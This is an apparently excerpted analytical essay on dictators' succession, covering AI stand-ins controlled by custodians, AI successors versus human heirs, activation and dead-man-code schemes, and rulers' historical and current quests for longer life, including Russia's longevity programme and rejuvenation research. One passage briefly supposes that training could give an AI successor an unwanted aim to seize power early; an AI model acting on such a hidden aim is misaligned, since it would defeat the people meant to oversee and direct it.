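Officials' statements about who is in charge are weak evidence, as a loyal minister's report of meeting an unseen ruler would be, and an outsider can learn more from who benefits. Romans laughed at the decree for Deiotarus because he was Caesar's enemy and Caesar became generous to him only after Caesar's own death. If a stand-in suddenly favours people the ruler hated, and they have recently paid or visited its custodian, the custodian is probably making the decisions. References to things the ruler could not have known prove nothing by themselves, since the system is supposed to deal with new events, but they would show that a document said to date from his lifetime was forged.

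The best evidence comes from disputes in which the custodian has something to gain. Suppose a system he controls rules in his favour in 95% of them, and an independent one in half. If an observer starts out thinking the two are equally likely, five rulings in a row for the custodian would raise the probability that he controls the system to 96%. A clever custodian would let himself lose sometimes, so the size of his losses matters more than their number. Losing the signing key, which he would not willingly give up, would be stronger evidence of an independent system than losing a palace, which he might give up to look honest.

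Outsiders can also watch what happens when the custodian is ill, abroad or out of favour. If the stand-in stops issuing orders while he is away, or its policies change when someone replaces him, he was probably ruling through it. If it orders his dismissal and the guards remove him, he was not in control, although the guards' commander may be.

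## Comparing an AI successor with a human heir

A ruler who wants his regime to outlast him can also name a person to take over. An *AI successor* would be an AI stand-in that he names in advance to start governing when he dies. It would avoid the best-known danger of a human heir, who may try to take power while the ruler is still alive. But a human heir is also useful for many of the same reasons that he is dangerous.

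### An heir's reasons to hurry

The political scientist John Herz named the crown prince problem in a 1952 article on dictators' successors. An heir's rank attracts allies who could help him remove the ruler, but without an heir, the ruler's supporters start preparing to fight over the succession while he is still alive. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *Autocracy* (1987) that a dictator probably hopes his country will run well after his death, but worries more that his chosen successor will kill him. Elizabeth I of England was reluctant to name a successor. She told the Scottish ambassador that the English never liked whoever was ruling them and kept "their eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed", according to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022).

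An heir may also rebel out of fear. Zhou (2021), in *Last step to the throne*, models a ruler who may dismiss an heir for becoming too powerful, and an heir who may rebel early because he expects dismissal. In the model, the danger is greatest in the middle of their relationship, because a new heir is too weak to be a threat and a dying ruler has no reason to replace the heir he has. Chinese heirs had good reason to fear dismissal. Zhou counts 27 crown princes who lost the title since 221 BC, of whom 21 were executed by the emperor who demoted them or by the next one.

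Most modern dictators who stay in power for long never name a successor. *Successor’s Dillemma* (Li, Yu and Zhang, 2015) covers 169 dictators who had ruled for more than ten years. Only 67 of them named a successor. They named 74 people in total, of whom 43 took over. Mao discarded Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao before he settled on Hua Guofeng.

### Why a son can afford to wait

Tullock thought that inheritance by the eldest son, or *primogeniture*, largely solved the problem, because "the son is wise to simply wait for his father to die". Waiting makes sense because the son is much younger than his father. Suppose a ruler of 60 will live to 80, and any heir will also die at 80. A son of 35 would rule for 25 years if he waited and 45 if he staged a successful coup today. If a failed coup would leave him with nothing, he should attempt one only if its chance of success is above 25/45, or 56%. A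 deputy of 55 would rule for five years if he waited and 25 after a successful coup, so he should attempt one if its chance of success is above 20%.

The deputy is even worse off if the ruler can dismiss him. With a 5% chance of dismissal each year, he has only a 36% chance of remaining heir after twenty years, and any coup with more than a 7% chance of success looks worth trying. Under a strict rule of birth, the eldest son has less reason to fear that his father will choose someone else.

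*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. It counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

| | Eldest son inherits | Election, mostly by nobles | Eldest brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
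| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22 years | 15 years | 10 years |

These figures imply about 0.7 depositions per 100 years of rule under primogeniture, 4.0 under election and 6.3 where brothers inherited. Some of the difference has other causes, such as the spread of parliaments, but after allowing for these, Kokkonen and Sundell found a 63% lower risk under primogeniture than under election. They got a similar result when they compared each state with itself under different rules, to address the possibility that only kings who were already secure could introduce primogeniture. They conclude that a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with an heir of about his own age.

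Primogeniture also made the handover safer. A later study of civil wars in 28 European states over 800 years used monarchs' natural deaths to isolate the effect of a succession, according to its abstract in Opalo (2020), *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*. The study found that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war, but that far fewer succession wars broke out once hereditary monarchies had replaced elective ones.

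Primogeniture sometimes put a fool or a child on the throne. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* points out that other systems of succession tended to supply adults who were readier for battle. Kokkonen and Sundell found that primogeniture at first made a monarch more likely to lose his throne to foreign enemies, and became an advantage only after two or three centuries. Some sons also overthrow their fathers instead of waiting to inherit, as Qaboos bin Said did in Oman in 1970 and Qatar's crown prince did in 1995.

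### What makes a modern heir effective

Few dictators today can invoke a hereditary right to rule, but some still hand power to their sons. Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, examined 258 autocrats since the Second World War who were not monarchs and found 22 cases in which a father might have passed power to a son. In seven of them, the ruler had come to power before his party existed. Five of those seven rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the 15 cases where the party existed before the ruler came to power, only three sons succeeded their fathers. Brownlee argues that officials who have never chosen a leader accept the son to avoid a fight, whereas an established party usually promotes one of its own. Relatives closer to the ruler's age were more dangerous than sons. Hafez al-Assad survived a coup attempt by his brother Rifaat in 1983,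 and Teodoro Obiang overthrew his uncle in Equatorial Guinea in 1979.

An heir can also protect the ruler from other rivals. Konrad and Mui (2017), in *The Prince--or Better No Prince?*, call this the *barrier effect*. A general who wants the throne has to defeat both the ruler and the heir, who has a strong reason to resist. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, found that dictators with settled succession rules face fewer coup attempts. They argue that some members of the elite then have more to gain by waiting than by plotting, so plotters find it harder to recruit partners.

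A succession rule works best if it names somebody who already has power. Meng's *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021) finds that African autocracies whose constitutions made the vice-president the successor were more likely to have peaceful transitions. A vice-president has money and jobs to hand out, which deters other factions from challenging the procedure. Naming someone without a power base is ineffective, as in Togo, where the constitution made the speaker of parliament interim president if the president died. When Gnassingbé Eyadéma died in February 2005, the speaker was abroad, the army closed the borders, and Eyadéma's son Faure took over.

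A serious objection to all these findings about modern heirs is that rulers may name heirs because they are already safe. *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* (Sharman, 2023) used a machine-learning model to estimate yearly coup risk in 103 countries, and found that autocracies were less likely to have a vice-president when the risk was high. If safer rulers are more likely to name heirs, part of the apparent benefit of having an heir comes from that existing safety. Frantz and Stein used a statistical method meant to separate cause from effect, so their result may still hold, but the true benefit is probably smaller than it appears in simple comparisons.

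Sharman adds that when a ruler names an heir, the other contenders learn that they have lost. Mugabe's rivals in Zimbabwe moved against him once his wife's succession looked settled. Mexico's ruling party avoided this problem for decades. Each president appeared to be considering three or four ministers and revealed his choice as late as possible, which left the losers little time to react. Power changed hands peacefully 11 times between 1934 and 2000.

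### What changes when the heir is a machine

An AI successor gains nothing from taking power early, provided that its training has not given it an unwanted aim. It does not age and can stay switched off until the ruler dies. It has no family to enrich and no faction of its own. A ruler who changes his mind can replace it without creating a disgraced prince who fears execution.

By Meng's standard, though, an AI would be a very weak successor. A computer that has never run a ministry has no clients who would lose their jobs if a general ignored it, which puts it in a position like that of the Togolese speaker. The ruler could strengthen it by putting it in charge of the payroll or some armed drones while he was alive, but its custodians would then have power over those too. He would also need to give his officials time to get used to it. Hafez al-Assad spent six years building support for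 his son Bashar, which nobody can do for a system that is switched off.

The AI system's custodians also have an heir's motive to hurry the succession, since their power would grow enormously on the day the system took over. A 55-year-old official who expects to control it would, like the 55-year-old deputy, have fewer years in power the longer the ruler lived. He is less dangerous in one respect, because the ruler has not publicly told the army to prepare to obey him. But the ruler might not recognise him as a rival, and so might watch him less closely than he would a crown prince.

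Another problem is that an AI successor might never leave office. Frantz and Stein's argument depends on ambitious people having something to wait for. A Mexican minister who lost the nomination could at least hope for a post under the winner, and the presidency would be open again in six years. If an AI holds the top job permanently, a general who wants it can get it only by force. Some of his colleagues might welcome a permanent AI ruler, because they would not have to fear a rival getting the job and purging them. The arrangement would therefore appeal most to cautious officials, who do not usually lead coups.

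### Deciding that the ruler is dead or unfit

An AI successor that is kept switched off creates an *activation problem*, because someone has to decide when to switch it on. A similar problem arises with human heirs, and some have exploited it. In November 1987 Tunisia's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had a group of doctors sign a statement that President Habib Bourguiba, who was 84 and would live for another 12 years, was no longer fit to govern. The constitution made the prime minister the successor, so Ben Ali became president that morning.

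Bourguiba's mind really was failing, which shows how hard it can be to tell a proper activation from a coup. If a ruler has a 4% chance of dying or becoming incapacitated in a given year, and his custodians have a 1% chance of falsely declaring that he has, then one activation in five would be a coup.

The ruler could try to remove human judgement by sending the system a secret code every day, so that it would take over when the codes stopped. If he missed 1% of days for innocent reasons, a system that reacted to a single missed day would depose him by mistake three or four times a year. Waiting for three missed days in a row would cut this to less than once in 2,000 years if each day were independent. But an operation or a cut cable could stop the codes for a week, and plotters could stop them by locking him in a room. Officials who preferred to rule in a dead man's name, as Mullah Omar's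 deputy did, could keep sending the codes after the ruler's death.

Rulers sometimes recover after handing over power. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, fell ill in July 1974 and gave his powers to his chosen heir, Prince Juan Carlos, then took them back in September. Juan Carlos gave them up without a struggle. An AI successor's custodians might be less willing to return power. If the system was built from records of the ruler's healthy years and its decisions contradicted the orders he gave from his sickbed, they could present this as proof that he was no longer himself.

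A sensible design would separate the people who certify the ruler's condition from those who run the system, and give the system very little power at first. For the first month it might pay salaries but dismiss nobody. A false activation would then be easier to reverse, and anyone who arranged one would have less to gain. But rivals might use that month to organise.

### When an AI successor would make a ruler safer

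As a hypothetical example, suppose a ruler with no heir has a 5% chance of losing power each year, and that this would fall to 3% if his supporters were certain that a successor would take over and keep them in their posts. Having such a successor would raise his chance of staying in power for ten years from 60% to 74%, not counting any danger from the successor.

Let *q* be the probability that supporters believe in the AI successor. If they do, the risk is 3%, and if they do not, it stays at 5%, so the average is 5 − 2*q*. The custodians add *c* percentage points, because some of them may try to bring the succession forward. The total is

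5 − 2*q* + *c*

which is below 5 only if *c* is less than 2*q*. If *q* is 0.3, the custodians can add at most 0.6 points, or about one successful plot every 170 years. If nobody believes in the system, any danger from the custodians makes the ruler worse off than he would be with no heir at all.

The same formula works for people, with *c* as the danger from the heir himself.

| Successor | Belief (*q*) | Added danger (*c*) | Yearly risk of removal |
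|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.0% |
| Young son | 0.8 | 0.3 points | 3.7% |
| Powerful deputy of the ruler's age | 0.9 | 1.5 points | 4.7% |
| AI, switched off until the death | 0.3 | 0.4 points | 4.8% |
| AI that already runs part of the state | 0.6 | 1.4 points | 5.2% |

Different guesses would change the ranking, but an AI successor would have to be both widely believed in and tightly guarded to match the son. The formula may also overestimate the protection an AI successor offers. If Sharman is right and a credible heir lowers the risk by only one point, *c* must be below *q* rather than 2*q*. Because officers copy one another, a successor that only a few of them believe in may provide no protection.

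An AI successor makes the most sense for a ruler who has no suitable child and whose only plausible deputies are powerful men of his own age. Even such a ruler could reasonably choose not to name a successor, as most of the long-serving dictators in Li and colleagues' sample did.

### Combining a human heir with an AI stand-in

A ruler might instead name a person and leave him an AI stand-in as an adviser. The heir would have his own following and could claim the dead ruler's approval, as Hua Guofeng did with Mao's note. This should make the handover easier. But the arrangement would do little to protect the ruler's policies, because the heir could ignore the AI's advice or keep it secret. It also would not make the heir more patient.

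A stronger version would give the stand-in a veto, perhaps over dismissals or changes to the constitution. This might reassure officials who feared a purge. But heirs have escaped similar restrictions. Juan Carlos swore to uphold the principles of Franco's regime when Franco chose him as his successor in 1969. Franco died in 1975, and Spain held free elections in 1977.

Even a living predecessor can struggle to keep a veto. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, resigned in March 2019 but remained chairman for life of the Security Council, which gave him a say in major decisions. His chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, took the chairmanship from him during violent unrest in January 2022. Turkmenistan's Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedov has kept much more control since handing the presidency to his son in 2022. Karibayeva (2025) includes both countries in a study of managed successions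 in the former Soviet Union, which had very different outcomes. *In the Shadows of Great Men*, a study of autocracies around the world by Jiang, Xi and Xie, argues that an ageing leader's succession arrangements check the power of later leaders, but not permanently. An AI stand-in's veto would probably also work for a time, while the heir was weak and the dead ruler's appointees were still in their posts.

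The AI could also choose the heir and then withdraw. China's Yongzheng emperor did something similar in 1723, after his father had twice stripped a crown prince of his title. He wrote down his chosen son's name and had the paper sealed in a box behind a plaque in the palace, and the next four emperors came to the throne under this system. A son who did not know whether he was the heir had less reason to try to seize the throne early, and courtiers did not know which son to flatter. An AI could update its choice until the ruler died, and could pick someone who already had a following. But its custodians could alter the choice, and the ruler could get most of the benefit without an AI by keeping a written choice up to date himself.

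Finally, an AI stand-in could govern for a limited time, as a regent does for a child. When King John of England died in 1216, his son Henry III was nine. The regent, William Marshal, had to fight a civil war and a French prince who wanted the crown, and he made concessions to the nobles, including reissuing Magna Carta. According to OUPblog, such regencies almost always brought instability, but they had a natural end because the child grew up. An AI regent would need a fixed date for handing over to a person, and it would help if that person already had enough support to insist on the handover.

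## What rulers have tried in order to live longer

A ruler who stayed alive would need no successor, human or artificial, and for more than 2,000 years rulers have paid for attempts to prolong their lives. There is no good evidence that any of the treatments extended a ruler's life more than ordinary care would have, and several rulers probably died sooner because of what they took.

### Elixirs in imperial China

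In 219 BC Xu Fu told Qin Shi Huang that immortals lived on three mountains in the eastern sea. According to Sima Qian, the emperor paid for him to sail there with several thousand boys and girls. Other experts searched for the immortals' drug elsewhere. One of them, Master Lu, blamed evil spirits for the lack of results and advised the emperor to hide from them by keeping his whereabouts secret. The emperor had covered walkways built between his palaces and threatened to execute anyone who revealed where he was. This secrecy may later have made it easier to hide his death. In 212 BC Lu fled. The emperor complained about the money he had spent and had more than 460 scholars killed. Xu Fu later explained that giant fish had blocked his way, so the emperor went to the coast and shot one with a crossbow. He died soon afterwards, aged 49.

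Sima Qian served the dynasty that replaced Qin's and may have exaggerated, but other evidence supports his main point. In 2002 archaeologists found thousands of wooden documents in an old well at Liye, in Hunan province. They include the emperor's order for a nationwide search for an elixir and replies from local officials. One district reported that it had found nothing yet, and another offered a herb from a nearby mountain. The popular story that mercury pills killed the emperor has much weaker support. Sima Qian mentions mercury only in describing the tomb, and nobody has examined the body.

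Alchemists under the Tang dynasty (618–907) made elixirs from minerals. Gold doesn't tarnish, and they could turn cinnabar, a red ore, into liquid mercury and back again, so they reasoned that swallowing such substances would make the body equally durable. Many of the ingredients were poisonous. The eighteenth-century historian Zhao Yi counted six Tang emperors who took elixirs, but they did not all die of them. The case for poisoning is fairly good for Wuzong, who died in 846 at 31, and for Xuanzong, who died in 859 at 49. It is weaker for Xianzong. He became violently bad-tempered while taking elixirs, but many people at the time believed that a eunuch had murdered him in 820.

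Xianzong made his alchemist, Liu Mi, a prefect so that Liu could gather herbs in the mountains. In 819 an official named Pei Lin proposed that the people who made and recommended the elixirs should take them for a year first, and the emperor demoted him for it. When Wuzong fell ill, his alchemists told him that his bones were being replaced, so even his symptoms seemed to show that the treatment was working.

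What had happened to earlier emperors did not deter new ones for long. Xianzong's son Muzong had Liu Mi beaten to death, then took elixirs and died at 28. Xuanzong executed Wuzong's chief alchemist and later found another for himself.

### Blood, serum and procaine

In 1926 the Soviet government gave Alexander Bogdanov, a doctor and former rival of Lenin's, an institute in Moscow for research on blood transfusion. He believed that old and young people could benefit by exchanging blood. He tried this on himself several times and died in 1928 after an exchange with a student who had malaria and tuberculosis but survived.

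Alexander Bogomolets, a pathologist and president of Ukraine's Academy of Sciences, thought that people aged because their connective tissue deteriorated. He injected animals with cells from human spleen and bone marrow, then used their blood to make a serum. Small doses were supposed to stimulate the patient's connective tissue, but nobody has shown that the serum slowed ageing. In a 1938 book he argued that people could live to 150. The Soviet state paid for his institute and gave him a Stalin Prize, and Soviet doctors used the serum on wounded soldiers during the Second World War.

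Bogomolets died in 1946, aged 65. According to an anecdote, Stalin complained that the scientist had fooled everyone. There seems to be no reliable record that Stalin took the serum. Although the state's support for the research is well documented, claims about what Stalin hoped it would do for his own life are mostly guesswork.

Stalin's treatment of his doctors probably did him more harm than the serum's failure. His physician, Vladimir Vinogradov, reportedly advised him in early 1952 to rest and give up much of his work. The secret police arrested Vinogradov that November, and he was still in prison when Stalin had a fatal stroke at 74 the following March. Stalin's frightened guards and colleagues took many hours to send for other doctors.

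Communist Romania had more commercial success with Gerovital, a treatment based on the local anaesthetic procaine. Ana Aslan developed it at a state institute in Bucharest, and it attracted foreign patients who paid in hard currency. Stories about the presidents and film stars who used it were good advertising, but later studies did not find that it slowed ageing.

### Kim Il Sung's longevity institute

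Most of what outsiders know about Kim Il Sung's longevity institute comes from doctors who left North Korea. Kim So-yeon, who says she was one of his physicians before she fled in 1992, has described special diets, herbal medicines and transfusions of blood from people in their twenties. She also says he watched small children perform because his doctors thought laughter would prolong his life, and that he hoped to reach at least 100.

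Several defectors describe an institute devoted to the leader's health, and a state built so much around one man probably had one. Outsiders cannot check the details of these accounts, and defectors may gain attention by telling strange stories. Kim Il Sung died of a heart attack in 1994 at 82, a good age, but one that many people reach with ordinary medical care.

Kim Jong Il had access to the same medical system as his father, Kim Il Sung, and died at 69 or 70. When he had a stroke in 2008, the regime brought in the French neurosurgeon François-Xavier Roux, who later confirmed treating him.

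### Putin and Xi in Beijing

On 3 September 2025, a live broadcast of a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, talking about old age as they walked with Kim Jong Un. New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* reports that Xi said through an interpreter that "at 70 years old you're still a child". Putin replied that repeated organ transplants would let people grow younger and perhaps become immortal. Xi then mentioned predictions that people might live to 150 this century, the same age Bogomolets had promised.

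Reuters distributed the footage but withdrew it after the Chinese state broadcaster revoked the licence to use it, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025). Putin did not disown his remarks, and later said that modern medicine gave hope of much longer lives, which would have "social, political, and economic consequences". The exchange is good evidence that both men had thought about the subject, but it was small talk between two elderly men through interpreters, and neither said he was having any such treatment.

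### Who is behind Russia's programme

In February 2024 Putin announced a national project called "New Health Preservation Technologies". That June the Health Ministry wrote to research institutes demanding immediate proposals on ageing cells, the ageing immune system, the brain and printing living tissue, according to Meduza's *Who wants to live forever?* (2024), an investigation with Radio Free Europe's Russian unit, Systema. The deadline startled researchers, one of whom said that officials had received an order from above and "scrambled to fulfill it by any means possible".

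A source close to the Kremlin told Meduza that Mikhail Kovalchuk had persuaded Putin to back the longevity project, and two others said he had probably lobbied for it. Kovalchuk, an old friend of Putin's, heads the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's main nuclear research centre. He has told legislators that the United States has created a subspecies of human with limited self-awareness. The claim that he started the project rests on anonymous sources, but his part in the research is public.

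In November 2026 the Kurchatov Institute and a Moscow surgical centre announced a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates, according to Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026). Kovalchuk said that the institute kept more than 7,000 monkeys of 22 species, and that scientists were examining the blood vessels, brains and other organs of animals aged 18 to over 30. Such a collection could help scientists study how primates age, but it is not a treatment for Putin, who is already 74.

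Another leading figure is Maria Vorontsova, an endocrinologist whom journalists and the US government identify as Putin's elder daughter, though he has never publicly named her as his daughter. In 2025 the state-run Russian Science Foundation gave her 30 million roubles for a laboratory studying cell renewal and longevity, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. Novaya Gazeta Europe puts the grant at up to €308,000, whereas the foundation's standard grants that year were worth €41,000 to €71,700 annually. A Russian science journal noted that other scientists cited her work much less than that of most grant winners. This does not prove that her research is bad, but a reviewer in Moscow would be taking a risk by rejecting her application.

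Vorontsova set out a two-stage plan at a Moscow business school in October 2026. In the first stage, people would reach what she considers their natural limit of 85 to 90 years through healthy habits from childhood, good food and regular check-ups. In the second, they would "cheat God or nature" and live longer than that. Putin presumably has good access to check-ups already, so only the second stage would offer him much that is new.

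The state is also funding more ambitious work. In April 2026 a deputy science minister, Denis Sekirinsky, described a planned gene therapy to block RAGE, a receptor that he said makes cells age when it is activated. Officials call it a "vaccine" against ageing, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Develops ‘Anti-Aging Vaccine’ Targeting Cellular Aging* (2026). Scientists also hope to grow human organs inside genetically modified miniature pigs, with the first pig due by 2030. A Moscow military hospital has used bioprinting, which builds tissue from living cells, to print skin directly onto a patient's wound. A source told Meduza that some officials had imagined printing spare organs for themselves.

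In 2022 the investigative outlet Proekt reported that Putin had also tried a much older treatment, bathing in an extract of blood from young deer antlers. His defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had reportedly recommended it. Nobody has shown that these baths prolong life.

### How much of the $26 billion goes to longevity

News reports often put the cost of the Russian project at about $26 billion. Globes' *כך הפך פוטין את המרדף אחר אריכות ימים לפרויקט של 26 מיליארד* (2026), an Israeli reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, uses this figure, and The Moscow Times gives it as more than 2 trillion roubles. But the draft federal budget allots the project only about 18 billion roubles in total from 2027 to 2029, according to The Moscow Times' *На проект продления жизни Путина бросят 18 миллиардов рублей из бюджета* (2026).

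The larger figure probably includes ordinary health care. Russia has a separate national project called "Long and Active Life", which will receive 561 billion roubles over the same three years, according to ПРАЙМ's *На нацпроект "Продолжительная и активная жизнь" выделят 561 миллиард рублей* (2026). Despite its name, it pays for primary care, medical staff and the treatment of diseases such as cancer, heart disease and diabetes, as a Russian district's outline of the project shows. When both projects were new, in February 2025, the newspaper *Vedomosti* reported a total of 2 trillion roubles for new national health projects, in the plural. Later reports may have left out "Long and Active Life" and attributed the whole sum to the other project.

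The table converts the sums into dollars at the exchange rate implied by the 2-trillion-rouble estimate.

| Spending | Period | Roubles | US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cost of the longevity project | Not stated | Over 2 trillion | $26 billion |
| "Long and Active Life" | 2027–29 | 561 billion | $7.4 billion |
| "New Health Preservation Technologies" | 2027–29 | 18 billion | $240 million |
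| Longevity medicine, causes of ageing and bioprinting | 2027 | 1.05 billion | $14 million |

Even the 18 billion roubles is mostly for purposes other than longevity. A Russian summary of the project lists five parts, only one of which is mainly about longevity. The others include clinical research, new drugs and devices, and replacing imported medicines with Russian ones. At its first meeting, the project's committee discussed drugs for cancer, heart attacks and diabetes, as well as tests of biological age, according to GxP News' *The government held its first meeting on the “New technologies for preserving* (2025).

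The three items in the table's last row make up about 18% of the project's budget for 2027. Some research on ageing may be listed under other headings, and the Kurchatov Institute has its own funds, so $14 million is not all that Russia spends. Still, the total is probably far closer to tens of millions of dollars a year than to $26 billion.

Money may not be the main obstacle. Mikhail Batin, a longevity campaigner who left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, asked Meduza, "They can allocate the money, but who's going to create the technology?" Gero, a promising longevity start-up, cut its ties with Russia starting in 2018 and now works from Serbia.

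### Saudi Arabia and China

Saudi Arabia has been more open than Russia about funding research into healthy ageing, and seems to have committed much more money to it. Its Hevolution Foundation, whose board Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs, said it could spend up to $1 billion a year. By early 2025 it reported commitments of about $400 million in total, well below that rate. Much of the money goes to universities abroad, where scientists can publish disappointing results without offending a ruler. The crown prince is 41, so he can wait much longer for results than Putin can.

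China's spending is harder to establish, because the state funds research on ageing through many general programmes. In 2019 an online advertisement linked to Beijing's 301 Hospital, which treats senior leaders, promoted a "981 project" to help them live to 150. It soon disappeared from Chinese websites. The advertisement shows that whoever placed it expected the idea to attract customers, but it is poor evidence of a secret programme.

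### Why long-lived rulers prove little

Many modern rulers live well past the average age of death in their countries. Putin has already passed the life expectancy of Russian men, which is about 67. But that average includes men who died young, and anyone still ruling at 70 did not. Rulers also have clean water, constant medical attention and the best surgeons. Deng Xiaoping smoked heavily for most of his life and lived to 92, ten years longer than Kim Il Sung. To show that a special treatment worked, researchers would need to compare rulers who had it with similar people who had the same ordinary care without it, and no ruler's court has published such a comparison.

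It is also hard to find out at a ruler's court that a treatment is failing, because the scientist wants to keep his funding and the ruler wants to believe him. Pei Lin lost his post for proposing a test, and Vinogradov went to prison some months after giving unwelcome advice. Russian researchers today can complain anonymously to journalists, but that is unlikely to stop a project run by the president's daughter and one of his friends.

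### Looking healthy

A ruler can gain politically from seeming healthy whether or not he lives any longer. In July 1966 Mao, then 72, swam in the Yangtze before he returned to Beijing to push the Cultural Revolution forward. The official press reported that he swam nearly 15 kilometres in 65 minutes, far faster than any Olympic champion could without a very strong current. North Korean photographers chose angles that hid the large growth on Kim Il Sung's neck. Putin has posed bare-chested on horseback and plunged into icy water on camera.

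Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model of loyalty suggests why rulers take this trouble. Suppose again, for illustration, that supporters have a 0.2 chance of keeping their posts under a new leader, and that a rumour of illness lowers their estimate of the ruler's chance of surviving the next period from 0.95 to 0.6. The advantage of staying loyal falls from 0.76 to 0.48, and a vigorous public appearance might restore it. Convincing supporters that a new drug had raised the ruler's chance from 0.95 to 0.97 would add less than 0.02 to that advantage.

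A publicised search for longer life can work against a ruler by reminding people that he is old. A source at a Moscow hospital described Putin's project to Meduza as "the whims of an aging Politburo", recalling the Soviet leadership of the early 1980s, when three general secretaries died in office in less than two and a half years.

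## Judging whether AI-driven medicine could keep an ageing ruler alive

To keep an old ruler alive for decades, doctors would have to slow, stop or reverse ageing itself. Curing the diseases that kill old people would add only a few years, because of a pattern in death rates that the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed in the early nineteenth century.

### How much a 74-year-old could gain

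Under the *Gompertz law*, an adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years, according to *Universal patterns of aging*, a chapter on the website of Israel's Weizmann Institute. The rise slows at around age 90, and people over 100 have roughly a 50% chance of dying each year.

If someone's yearly risk of death is *h* now, it will be *h* × 2^(*t*/8) in *t* years. Halving the risk at every age gives a person the risks of someone eight years younger. A person who had this benefit from youth would live about eight years longer on average, but someone who is already 74 would gain less. If a man of 74 has a yearly risk of 4%, an illustrative figure, he has 11.2 years left on average. Halving his risk, to that of a man of 66, would raise this to 16.1 years, a gain of about five. The table applies the same formula to other changes in risk.

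| What happens at 74 | Yearly risk just afterwards | Average years left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 11.2 |
| A disease behind a quarter of deaths disappears | 3% | 13.1 |
| Ageing slows to half speed | 4% | 14.5 |
| The risk halves at every age | 2% | 16.1 |
| Ageing stops | 4% | 25.0 |
| He returns once to the body of a 50-year-old | 0.5% | 28.5 |

Curing one disease would give an ageing ruler less than two more years, because something else would soon kill him. For whole populations, the public health researcher Olshansky estimates in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* that curing cancer would add about three years to life expectancy and curing heart disease about 4.5. Curing every fatal disease would raise life expectancy at birth only to about 90. Past medical progress has lowered people's risk of dying at each age, but the risk still rises exponentially as they get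 older, as Saloni Dattani explains in *Longevity*, an episode of the Works in Progress podcast.

Slowing ageing to half speed also helps a 74-year-old man surprisingly little, because he keeps the risk of death he already has. An old ruler needs a treatment that makes him biologically younger.

### Making old cells younger

Partial cellular reprogramming comes closest to that. Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012 for finding four genes that can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. A heart cell that reverted completely would stop being a heart cell and might grow into a tumour. In partial reprogramming, scientists switch on some of these genes for a limited time, hoping the cell will work like a young one and keep its original function.

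The first human trial began in June 2026. Life Biosciences, a Boston company, is testing a therapy called ER-100 that uses three of the four genes. It leaves out the one most closely linked to cancer, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026). Doctors inject a virus carrying the genes into one eye of a patient with optic nerve damage. The genes are active only while the patient takes a common antibiotic, so doctors can turn them off.

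On 8 October the company reported on its first three patients, all with glaucoma. The treatment appeared safe and two of the three had early signs of better vision, according to Park's *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (*Time*, 2026). The patients had received the lowest dose, and an independent safety board has since approved tripling it for the next group. The results came from day 56, when the eight-week course of antibiotics was due to end. DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) ("Rejuvenation therapy used in humans for the first time") notes that nobody yet knows whether the improvement will last. Scores on vision tests also vary from day to day, so two improvements out of three could be luck.

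Even complete success in the eye would be a long way from rejuvenating a ruler. Doctors would have to get the genes into most of his organs, and the right dose for the liver might be wrong for the heart. If a few cells were reprogrammed too far, he could get cancer. Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, quotes the longevity researcher Matt Kaeberlein, who thinks that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high" and that the eye is a good place to start because mistakes there are less likely to kill. The company's chief scientist told Ledford that it was not attempting whole-body rejuvenation at this point. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include a cancer biologist, expresses doubt that reprogramming or any other leading proposal will let people live as long as they like, because the body's systems depend closely on one another.

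### Replacing organs

Putin told Xi that repeated organ transplants might make people immortal. Surgeons already transplant human hearts, livers and kidneys routinely, and a ruler would not have to wait his turn for one. Pigs with edited genes could make the supply almost unlimited. Miller (2026) reported in *Pig kidney functions for record 271 days inside man awaiting human transplant* that a pig kidney worked for 271 days in Tim Andrews, an American patient. His doctors presented it as a way to avoid dialysis until he could get a human kidney. Vohnoutka (2026) reported in *'I'm Amazed Every Day'* that by November 2026 a woman in New Hampshire had lived with a pig kidney for a year, longer than any other known patient, and that larger trials were due to start in January.

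Pig liver transplants are much less advanced. In June 2026, Fieldhouse described the transplant of a pig liver and kidneys into a brain-dead person. The organs worked for 36 hours before showing signs of rejection (Fieldhouse, 2026, *In a first, scientists transplanted both a pig liver and kidneys*).

A new kidney can save someone whose kidneys are failing, but it does little for an old man who is more likely to die of something else. Transplant patients usually have to take drugs that weaken the immune system, which makes infections and some cancers more likely. Major surgery also becomes more dangerous with age, and surgeons cannot replace all of a patient's blood vessels, muscles and bones.

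Surgeons cannot replace the ruler's brain either, because it holds his memories, opinions and habits. Suppose, again for illustration, that a fifth of a 74-year-old's risk of death comes from strokes, dementia and other brain disorders. Even if surgeons could remove all the rest of his risk without any deaths during surgery, he would have only about 24 years left on average. He might spend many of them unable to govern, since about a third of Americans aged 85 or over have Alzheimer's dementia. The antibody lecanemab slowed decline by roughly a quarter over 18 months in people with early Alzheimer's, but did not stop it.

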